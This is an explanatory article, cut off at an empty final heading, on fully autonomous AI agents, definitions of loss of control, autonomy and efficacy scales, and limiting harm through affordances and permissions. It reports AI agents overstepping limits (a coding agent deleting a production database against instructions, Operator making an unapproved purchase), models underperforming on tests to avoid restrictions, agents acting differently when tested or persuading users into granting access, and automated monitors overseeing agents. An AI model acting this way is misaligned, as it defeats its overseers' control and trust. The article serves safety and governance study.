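# Fully Autonomous AI Systems and How Their Environment Limits Risk

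## Agents, environments and loss of control

A fully autonomous AI system carries out a task without people directing, approving or supervising it while it runs. Simple machines have long done narrow jobs this way. In recent years, companies have connected language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text, to tools for browsing the web, running code and spending money. How much harm such a system can do depends both on the system itself and on its environment, meaning the computer it runs on, the accounts and networks it can access, and the people and institutions whose cooperation it needs. Researchers call the worst outcomes "loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

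### The cycle of observing and acting

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect, including files, networks, accounts, machines and people.

The idea of an agent is older than language models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. Under the earliest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser added in 1997 that an agent acts "so as to affect what it senses in the future". This creates a feedback loop, because each action changes what the agent encounters next. In reinforcement learning, where a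 program learns by trial and error, the program also receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. A language-model agent in use usually has no such number to guide it and works instead from a goal that someone typed in ordinary words.

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, which has no further effect unless a person or program acts on it. Developers turn the model into an agent by writing software around it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this software and its tools "scaffolding". The report is a survey of the science, on which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised. Typically, the software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a memory file or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software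 carries it out, adds the result to the model's input text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

An agent works in a loop, so one mistake can lead to others. An agent that misreads a price may place an order, take the confirmation as a sign of success and then pay the invoice, whereas a chatbot that misreads it gives only one wrong reply. The loop also provides a way to limit the agent, because the model can affect the world only through requests that other software executes. Whoever controls that software decides which requests take effect, as long as the software has no security flaws.

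The distinction between a model and a system matters because developers can build one model into many systems, and those systems can differ enormously in what they can damage. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

People often say that a model "can" do something dangerous and leave it there. The word covers three separate facts.

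Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "capability" to mean behaviour that a system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources. Propensity is what the system tends to do in real use. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access. A permission authorises the system to use an affordance in a given way. For instance, an agent might be able to reach a social media site and read it without having permission to post.

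Suppose a company installs the same language model in three places. The model plans well, but its one bad tendency is to pursue the largest result it can find when its instructions leave a limit unstated.

In the first setting, the system plays a board game against an employee through a program that accepts only legal moves. Its bad tendency leads it to attack recklessly, and the worst outcome is a lost game. Even behaviour that sounds alarming can have trivial effects in a game. Bengio and colleagues mention a game-playing AI that explained its silence by falsely telling another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was deception by any ordinary standard, but it had no effect outside the game.

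In the second setting, the model reads stock levels and drafts purchase orders, which a clerk approves. If it drafts an order for 40,000 printer cartridges when the office needs 40, the clerk can delete the order. Because the model can only draft orders, the protection depends on how carefully the clerk checks them, which varies. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort.

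In the third setting, the model has the supplier login and the company card and places orders itself, so the same error reaches the supplier within seconds. The size of the loss depends on the card's limit, whether the supplier questions an unusual order, and how soon someone checks the card statement.

The model was the same in the first and third settings, but its capability and propensities matter as much as its environment. A weaker model that could not get through the supplier's checkout would do no harm in the third setting, and neither would an equally strong model that reliably asked about missing limits. Bengio and colleagues base their account of loss of control on the same three factors: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to cause harm. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*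 (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, also separates these factors. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies following the Code must examine a model's capabilities, propensities such as a tendency to state falsehoods, and affordances such as access to tools.

People can easily mistake a model's trained behaviour for a limit in its environment. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, only to find the cheapest option for a product, and Operator bought it. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, so the user was supposed to approve the payment first. But this approval step existed only in the model's training, which makes it a propensity, and Operator already had the means to pay. If the payment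 had required the user's own click, Operator could not have completed the purchase without the user.

The three factors also differ in how well outsiders can measure them. Propensity is hard to measure because an agent can behave as intended until its setting changes. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal, which only the new layout revealed. Some language models also now produce different output when the prompt looks like a test, which makes their propensity even harder to measure. Capability is hard to measure for a related reason. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions,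 so a low score does not prove that a model lacks the capability.

Affordances seem easier to inspect, because an administrator can list the accounts, network connections and spending limits open to an agent without knowing how it works internally. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities would lead to loss of control, or at what level, so they base their practical advice on deployment context, affordances and permissions. But a list of affordances can be misleading, because what an agent can do in its environment depends partly on its capabilities. If a model plays a board game on a computer with internet access and can break out of the game program, its real affordances are those of the computer. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

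### What counts as loss of control

Other industries use "loss of control" for events that people often survive and correct. In aviation, for example, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. Writers on AI have mostly used the phrase for something more serious, but they disagree about how serious, so whether loss of control has already happened depends on which definition is used.

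Stix and colleagues compare two influential definitions of loss of control. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, reserved the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Code of Practice refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be permanent or even long.

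The test case is a coding agent that deleted an entire production database, the live store of a company's data, after explicit instructions to change nothing. The user had plainly failed to direct the agent reliably, but regaining control was simple.

| Definition | What has to happen | Must the loss be hard to reverse? | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice* | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
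| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes: no clear path back | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | The same | Yes: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in 2025 | Any item on a list that includes acting against instructions | No | Yes |

The 2026 wording is slightly broader than the 2025 wording because it now clearly includes cases where control can be regained only at ruinous expense, though the 2026 glossary keeps the older phrase. Bengio and colleagues limit their discussion to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. In the *passive* kind, society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens without any system resisting. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely active loss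 of control is, with some finding it implausible and others considering human extinction a plausible result.

Stix and colleagues argue that the Code's drafters cannot have meant loss of control to include a wiped database. Their first reason is that the concrete scenarios in the research literature all describe far larger disasters. This is weak evidence, since researchers' choice of scenarios does not settle what the drafters meant. Their second, better reason is that the Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One company's lost data meets neither condition. The drafting history also supports this narrow reading. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. CSET, a policy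 research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, so the narrow reading probably affects what companies decide to test for more than it affects court rulings.

### Degrees of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by degree rather than choosing between the definitions. They use two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the system and any process it has already started. Cancelling the ordering agent's login prevents it from placing more orders, but someone must still stop the lorry full of cartridges.

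*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The database incident and the Operator purchase are both deviations, which Stix and colleagues do not regard as loss of control proper. *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One of their examples is a published scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and its main case is human extinction.

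To place the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, which served as a stand-in for both measures. They put the estimates on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

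A loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. Deviation becomes bounded loss of control at roughly $1.4 billion, or 62 points. This threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Of the 12 scenarios, eight are classed as bounded loss of control and four, all extinctions, as strict loss of control.

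The categories are more useful than the graph. One dollar figure supplies both coordinates, so every scenario falls on the diagonal and the graph cannot show one that is severe but brief, or persistent but not severe. A program that copies itself across thousands of machines and does little else would be persistent but not severe, while an agent that sells a pension fund's holdings at a terrible price in one afternoon and then stops would be severe but brief. Stix and colleagues accept that economic impact is an imperfect proxy and invite better methods. The lower boundary of $1.4 billion is also less exact than it looks. The smallest scenario they plotted would cost about $30 billion, some twenty times more, so the boundary could move a long way without reclassifying any of the 12.

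The absence of people matters most for how long a deviation persists. Deviation is mild partly because it is easy to stop, but someone has to be there to stop it. The database agent and Operator were each working for a particular user, who learned of the mistake and could end the session. Without a user, the same small lapse can repeat for a night or a month, with each repetition building on the last. Something else might still interrupt it. The account might run out of money, a supplier might call to ask about an order for 40,000 cartridges, or the machine might lose power. The central problem of running AI systems without supervision is whether such obstacles are dependable or merely lucky.

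## What it means to operate without human involvement

People can take part in an AI system's work in six ways. For the agent that buys office supplies, a manager sets the goal, perhaps to keep the stockroom full for less than $2,000 a month. A clerk may approve each order before it goes out. Someone may supervise the agent by watching its orders as it places them, and may intervene by correcting or stopping it. At the end of the month, an accountant reviews what it bought. Somebody also has to maintain the system by renewing the supplier login, paying for the computing and fixing whatever breaks.

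Engineers who describe a system as working without human involvement usually mean only that nobody approves its actions, supervises it or intervenes while it runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes this usage from robotics, where autonomy means "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". A robot can meet that standard even if people assign its job and change its batteries.

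Human involvement before or after a run protects less than involvement during it. An accountant who finds 40,000 printer cartridges on the statement can stop the agent's order for next month, but the supplier has already sent this month's. The need for maintenance is an even slower check. If everyone forgets about the agent, it keeps buying until its login expires or the bank declines the card.

### Four definitions of full autonomy

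Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted a six-level scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote for cars. They use "principal" to mean the person or people an agent works for. At A.0, the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1, it handles a single task alone, and at A.2 a range of tasks, though the principal must stay ready to take over. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything itself "in certain circumstances", and a person oversees it in others. At A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

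The step from A.4 to A.5 removes both the person and the restriction to certain circumstances. Removing them together makes sense for cars, because a taxi that can drive itself only in dry weather needs someone to take over when it rains. It makes less sense for office software, since an agent that only reorders stationery, and that nobody has looked at for a year, has no oversight but does not perform "all tasks".

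Feng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking only what the user does. They imagine one agent whose model, tools and computer stay fixed, and give it the same request at every level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As an *operator*, the user plans the research and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of an article.
- As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
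- As a *consultant*, the user comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may have no way to take control directly.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot continue, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- As an *observer*, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and has a single control, an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability and environment, because the same agent could work at any of these levels. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run in the background for years with nobody watching, while a far more capable agent with a browser and a command line could ask permission before every click. The calculator agent is more autonomous, although it can affect almost nothing.

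*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses between two branches of the program, or decides which function to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only the functions that people have given it. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

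The paper's text describes fully autonomous agents as capable of "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels leaves out the condition about constraints. By the table's wording, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are all fully autonomous because they write and run new programs, even when a user approves every command. With that condition included, the classification depends on where the code runs. An agent whose code runs in a sealed container, cut off from the network and from other files, stays within predefined constraints and so is not fully autonomous, even if nobody is watching.

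The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses a narrower definition for weapons. It considers a weapon autonomous if the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person activates it. The definition covers only the use of force, so a weapon can qualify even if a person steers or refuels it. The person who activates the weapon may also limit it to a small area or a few minutes of operation without making it any less autonomous under this definition.

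| Definition | What makes a system fully autonomous | What people may still do | Do limits on the environment rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | It performs all tasks without oversight or control | Nothing that directs or controls it while it runs | No |
| Feng and colleagues | It plans, decides and acts without the user | Make the request, read the log, switch it off | No |
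| Mitchell and colleagues | It writes and runs code beyond predefined constraints | Make the request | Yes |
| Red Cross | It selects and engages targets once activated | Choose when and where to activate it | No |

Mitchell and colleagues include the absence of limits in their definition of full autonomy. Under this definition, an agent that is effectively restricted is not fully autonomous, so it makes no sense to ask whether a fully autonomous agent is safe in a restricted environment. The other definitions separate human involvement from what the system can reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for a fully autonomous system whose effects are wholly contained, and Feng and colleagues suggest that a closed environment may be one of the few places where an observer-level agent is justified.

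Whether a person is watching an agent and what the agent can reach are more useful for judging risk when treated as separate questions. An unattended agent in a sealed container depends on the container for safety, while a closely watched agent on an open network depends on the person watching, and both can go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues' objection to fully autonomous agents, stated in their title, therefore does not cover every program that runs unattended.

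### Where the definitions disagree

An AI system's autonomy rating can depend on which kinds of human involvement count. No person chooses any of the moves made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still rate its autonomy at only A.3, because people start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it complies with tournament rules.

The need for someone to start and maintain AlphaGo is a poor reason for a low rating. Every system in use needs this, so if it counted, none would ever reach A.5. The A.3 description does not fit either, since it refers to a system that relies on people for critical decisions, and the critical decisions in Go are the moves, which AlphaGo chooses. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the person at the board would be an observer during a game. Applied to a board game, the Red Cross's approach would also count AlphaGo as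 autonomous from the moment someone started it. Mitchell and colleagues' definition would exclude it because it does not write code. The simplest description is that AlphaGo plays Go with full autonomy, which causes little concern because it can only play Go.

The opposite problem arises when a person is formally involved but has no effect. If a clerk clicks "yes" on every order, the agent buys exactly what it would have bought alone. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping, and warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also criticise company safety policies that treat an ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign. An agent that needs a single click of approval might not trigger the warning, even though its risks are similar to those of an agent that earns money alone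 if the user always clicks.

Psychologists have studied behaviour like this clerk's as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that in the data-labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. Participants were also less likely to make corrections when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting an agent's action takes extra effort too, since accepting an order takes one click, while rejecting it means working out what is wrong and what to do instead.

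Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. They were asked about matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none had also used experts on suitable tasks. A clerk who knows what the office needs, and who will have to explain a mistake, may therefore check more carefully than the laboratory results suggest.

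Training may help too, although it does not make people better at using AI advice in general. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, meaning a switch to a wrong answer that the AI recommended, was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. But the cadets' training and experience did not seem to make them less reluctant to accept correct advice. The experiment also did not test whether people supervising an agent would notice errors that the agent never mentions.

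Many users of real agents stop approving actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

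Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came from users who already had what they needed. The figures do not measure how many serious mistakes users let through.

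Another difficulty is that the supervisor may itself be software. Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI that makes the initial request. If a chatbot consults a medical agent and approves its actions, the medical agent has an approver even though no person has approved anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also accept that external control can come from another AI system. Each agent in a chain could therefore be rated as modestly autonomous even if no human is involved. Mitchell and colleagues' scale is clearer on this point because it divides control between humans and the system.

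Anthropic already supervises agents largely with automated systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it took effect. Over the month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined completed work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

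No team of people could have checked a billion decisions, so the monitors do work that would otherwise go undone. Staff see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, always after the event, and none of the unflagged ones unless they go looking. Most of the supervision therefore comes from the monitors, and its quality depends on how well they work. A fault shared by the agents and the monitors could go unnoticed for a long time.

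### How long agents work alone

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, points out that most attempts to evaluate autonomy rely on tests of capability. Such tests show what an agent could do if people left it alone, not what people let it do. The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person.

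METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* misleadingly describes this as the time the model "could work for". According to Anthropic's own study of Claude Code, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences.

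An agent's running time can differ greatly from the time a person would need for the same task. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents rebuilt existing programs in an isolated environment without internet access, a job that can take a person hours or days. Claude Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average, with runs ranging from 10 to 177 minutes. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, averaged 17.5 minutes. Claude took almost five times as long and passed 65.1% of the tests, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.5. Running time therefore depends heavily on how long an agent keeps testing and debugging, and a longer run does not necessarily mean a harder task or a much better result.

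In everyday use, agents mostly stop sooner. Anthropic's study found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling slightly. The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes part of it to growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements.

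Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Figures from its own staff offer some support. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares Claude Code's longest turns with METR's five-hour figure, but this adds little because Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable.

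Turn length is also a poor measure of supervision, because during a 45-minute turn the user may be reading every line or may be away from the computer. The figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is expected to be present. They leave out agents that run on a schedule with no user, for which the absence of human involvement matters most.

### How much people still do

Anthropic's data on its public API, the service through which other companies connect their software to Claude, come closer to covering unattended agents. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single request to use a tool, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share fell from 87% for minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

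Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's researchers checked its classifications by hand. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. The true share of calls with human involvement is therefore probably below 73%, which leaves at least a quarter with no apparent human involvement. Some of those may still have had a human reviewer at a later stage that Anthropic could not see. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so an agent that takes thousands of small steps has far more weight than one that takes three.

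According to Mint, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The 26% therefore measures supervised work, and Anthropic found no work at AL5 in any area it measured. AL5 is unusually demanding because the system would have to identify the problem itself, as well as solve it, test the solution and put it into use. People would not even set the goal, which is one of the six points at which they can be involved.

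The method leaves room for doubt about the exact percentage. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, so Anthropic used its own product to assess its own product. The scale may also explain part of the large rise since February. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, so slightly looser direction can be enough to move a task to AL4. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% at AL4.

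Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic report that the company's agents together worked more hours than its human employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six-to-one figure includes that waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for each hour of human work.

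So much waiting shows that people remain closely involved and that their attention is scarce. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". These conditions give a company a clear reason to drop approvals, since each one removed reduces waiting. They may also be peculiar to Anthropic. The report draws on internal data and 17 interviews, two of its four authors are Anthropic economists, and it cautions that many of the company's practices would not work elsewhere.

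In September 2026, OpenAI gave a similar account of its own research. It described an automated "research intern" that works under human direction and can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The closest thing to an outside check comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to staff, training information and results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. Readers cannot verify much of this because Anthropic, which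 had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that the public would therefore have to trust its judgement more than usual.

*Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is right for a system that performs every kind of task without oversight, as A.5 requires, but too strong for narrow jobs. Anthropic's API data include groups of tool calls in which agents seem to work largely alone. Claude scored each group from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that computer systems were running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 and 2.2, though Anthropic could not tell whether any money moved.

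One of the riskiest groups was also among the most autonomous, scoring 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Agents in this group added hidden code to software to steal the keys that give programs access to other services. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests, but the tool calls would look much the same whether the keys opened a real company's accounts or a dummy system built for the test.

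## How restricting the environment can bound harm

An agent that steals keys could ruin a real company, but the same theft in a dummy system might harm nobody. Any estimate of the harm an agent can do therefore has to account for its environment as well as its abilities.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in a single rating they call efficacy. They first place the agent on a scale of impact. An observation-only agent can change nothing. A constrained agent has few actions or weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. An intermediate agent can cause substantial and lasting change, and a comprehensive agent comes close to controlling its whole environment.

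They then sort environments into three types. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent influences the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly, and nobody can simply undo what it has done.

| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
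|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Every observation-only agent is rated E.0, because it has no effect of its own in any environment. The lowest rating for an agent that acts is E.1, for constrained powers in a simulation. E.2 covers intermediate powers in a simulation, such as the ability to redesign much of a virtual city, and constrained powers in a mediated environment, such as those of a chatbot that gives advice. E.3 covers comprehensive control of a simulation; intermediate influence through people, such as that of a program whose staffing plans a hospital usually follows; and constrained physical powers, such as those of a robot arm bolted to a bench. E.4 covers comprehensive influence through people and intermediate physical powers. E.5 covers comprehensive control of a physical environment.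 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples are fully autonomous humanoid robots and systems that control critical infrastructure.

Their ratings of real systems show how far efficacy can differ from autonomy. They rate AlphaGo A.3 for autonomy but only E.1 for efficacy. It has mastered Go, but the rules confine it to legal moves, and it can affect only the outcome of a game. Waymo's driverless cars get A.4 and E.4, one step above AlphaGo in autonomy and three steps above it in efficacy. The cars also do a narrow job, but they do it among pedestrians and other vehicles, where many of their actions are hard or impossible to reverse.

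Outside the observation-only column, each step down or to the right adds one to the rating. The matrix therefore treats a step in impact as equal to a step in environment, which produces some odd ties. An agent with total control of a sealed simulation gets the same E.3 as a weak robot, although only the robot could hurt someone, for example by breaking their wrist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as rough guides before deployment. They accept that the weight of each environment may need adjusting, and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility as factors.

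They also mention a possible measure of impact called empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. A score below 0.33 would count as constrained, and 0.67 or more as comprehensive. But empowerment doesn't measure the importance of what an agent controls, so a controller that could only open or close one circuit breaker would probably score low even if the breaker supplied a hospital.

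A larger difficulty is that the matrix has no clear cell for an agent that buys office supplies with a company card. Its environment is not simulated, because the money leaves a real account. It does not fit the definition of a mediated environment, because the supplier's website accepts the order without anyone interpreting it or deciding whether to act. It is not a physical environment either, because the agent does not move any objects itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel meet the same problem when they rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They give it E.3 and call its environment "primarily" mediated, but note that it can also shape the world more directly by sending commands to other software.

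The warehouse worker who packs the cartridges offers no protection as a human intermediary, because the worker has no reason to ask whether the office needs them. It would be better to add a fourth row for live networks, with ratings that depend on how easily people can undo an action. For example, a supplier can cancel an order before dispatch, but a cryptocurrency payment is usually final.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

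Stix and colleagues base their framework on deployment context, affordances and permissions, all of which people can change. This makes it more practical than a rating, which describes how much an agent can affect but not how an administrator can reduce it.

A system's deployment context is what it is for and where it works. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets both work in a military environment, but Stix and colleagues count only the targeting system as a high-stakes deployment. They call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and if complexity or a lack of time to respond could let one failure quickly set off others. They name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as likely cases. A malfunction in these places would probably do more damage, though it is not necessarily more likely. They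 would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Stix and colleagues advise administrators to ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then to consider every action that affordance would make possible. An email account lets an agent write to anyone, including people it doesn't work with. An agent that can create cloud computing accounts could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. When the task does need an affordance, administrators can use permissions to limit its use. Computer security usually follows the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires.

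An agent can have permission to post on a social media site without having access to the site. The permission has no effect until the agent gets access, which can make an unnecessary permission look harmless. If someone later connects the agent to the internet for a different purpose, it will be able to post, even though nobody considered posting when they connected it. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing all three parts of the framework at set intervals and whenever the risks change, which should catch some of these cases.

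Some permissions are so broad that they barely limit anything. An agent allowed to run any code on a machine can do whatever the machine can do, often without its user knowing, so the only remaining limit is what the machine is connected to. The unwanted purchase by OpenAI's Operator showed that a permission is a real limit only if something other than the agent's training enforces it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar set of factors, which it calls criticality, access and permissions. Access corresponds closely to affordances. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure might create new computing resources or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another location, while a customer service chatbot could do neither. Criticality means the importance of the systems that an agent interacts with, such as energy grids and financial systems.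 Considering criticality can reveal risks that a system's intended use does not suggest. The system that transcribes army documents has a harmless purpose, but an error or a break-in could have much worse results if its computer shares a network with the targeting system.

An administrator still has to decide which permissions to remove first. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) suggest giving the system test questions based on its real job and listing the affordances and permissions it would need to carry out the wrong answers it chooses. Administrators would then remove those that the wrong actions require but the right action does not.

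Their worked example concerns 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, in which only some lines have a classification mark. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks the AI system for a summary. The system could wrongly mark every unmarked line as top secret, wrongly mark every one as unclassified, or summarise the unmarked lines without marking them. The correct response is to propose a mark for each unmarked line, ask a human specialist to confirm it, and leave those lines out of the summary for now. Removing the system's permissions to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines blocks all three wrong responses and still allows the correct one.

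The example is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Pistillo and colleagues assume that the permissions are effectively enforced. They also acknowledge that such tests can have gaps in coverage. If nobody thought to ask about a harmful action, the test would not lead anyone to remove the permission that allows it. The method is also limited when right and wrong actions need the same permission. An agent that buys office supplies needs permission to spend money, and that permission is enough to place a ruinous order. In such cases, the administrator can only restrict how much the agent does with the permission.

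### The chance of harm and its size

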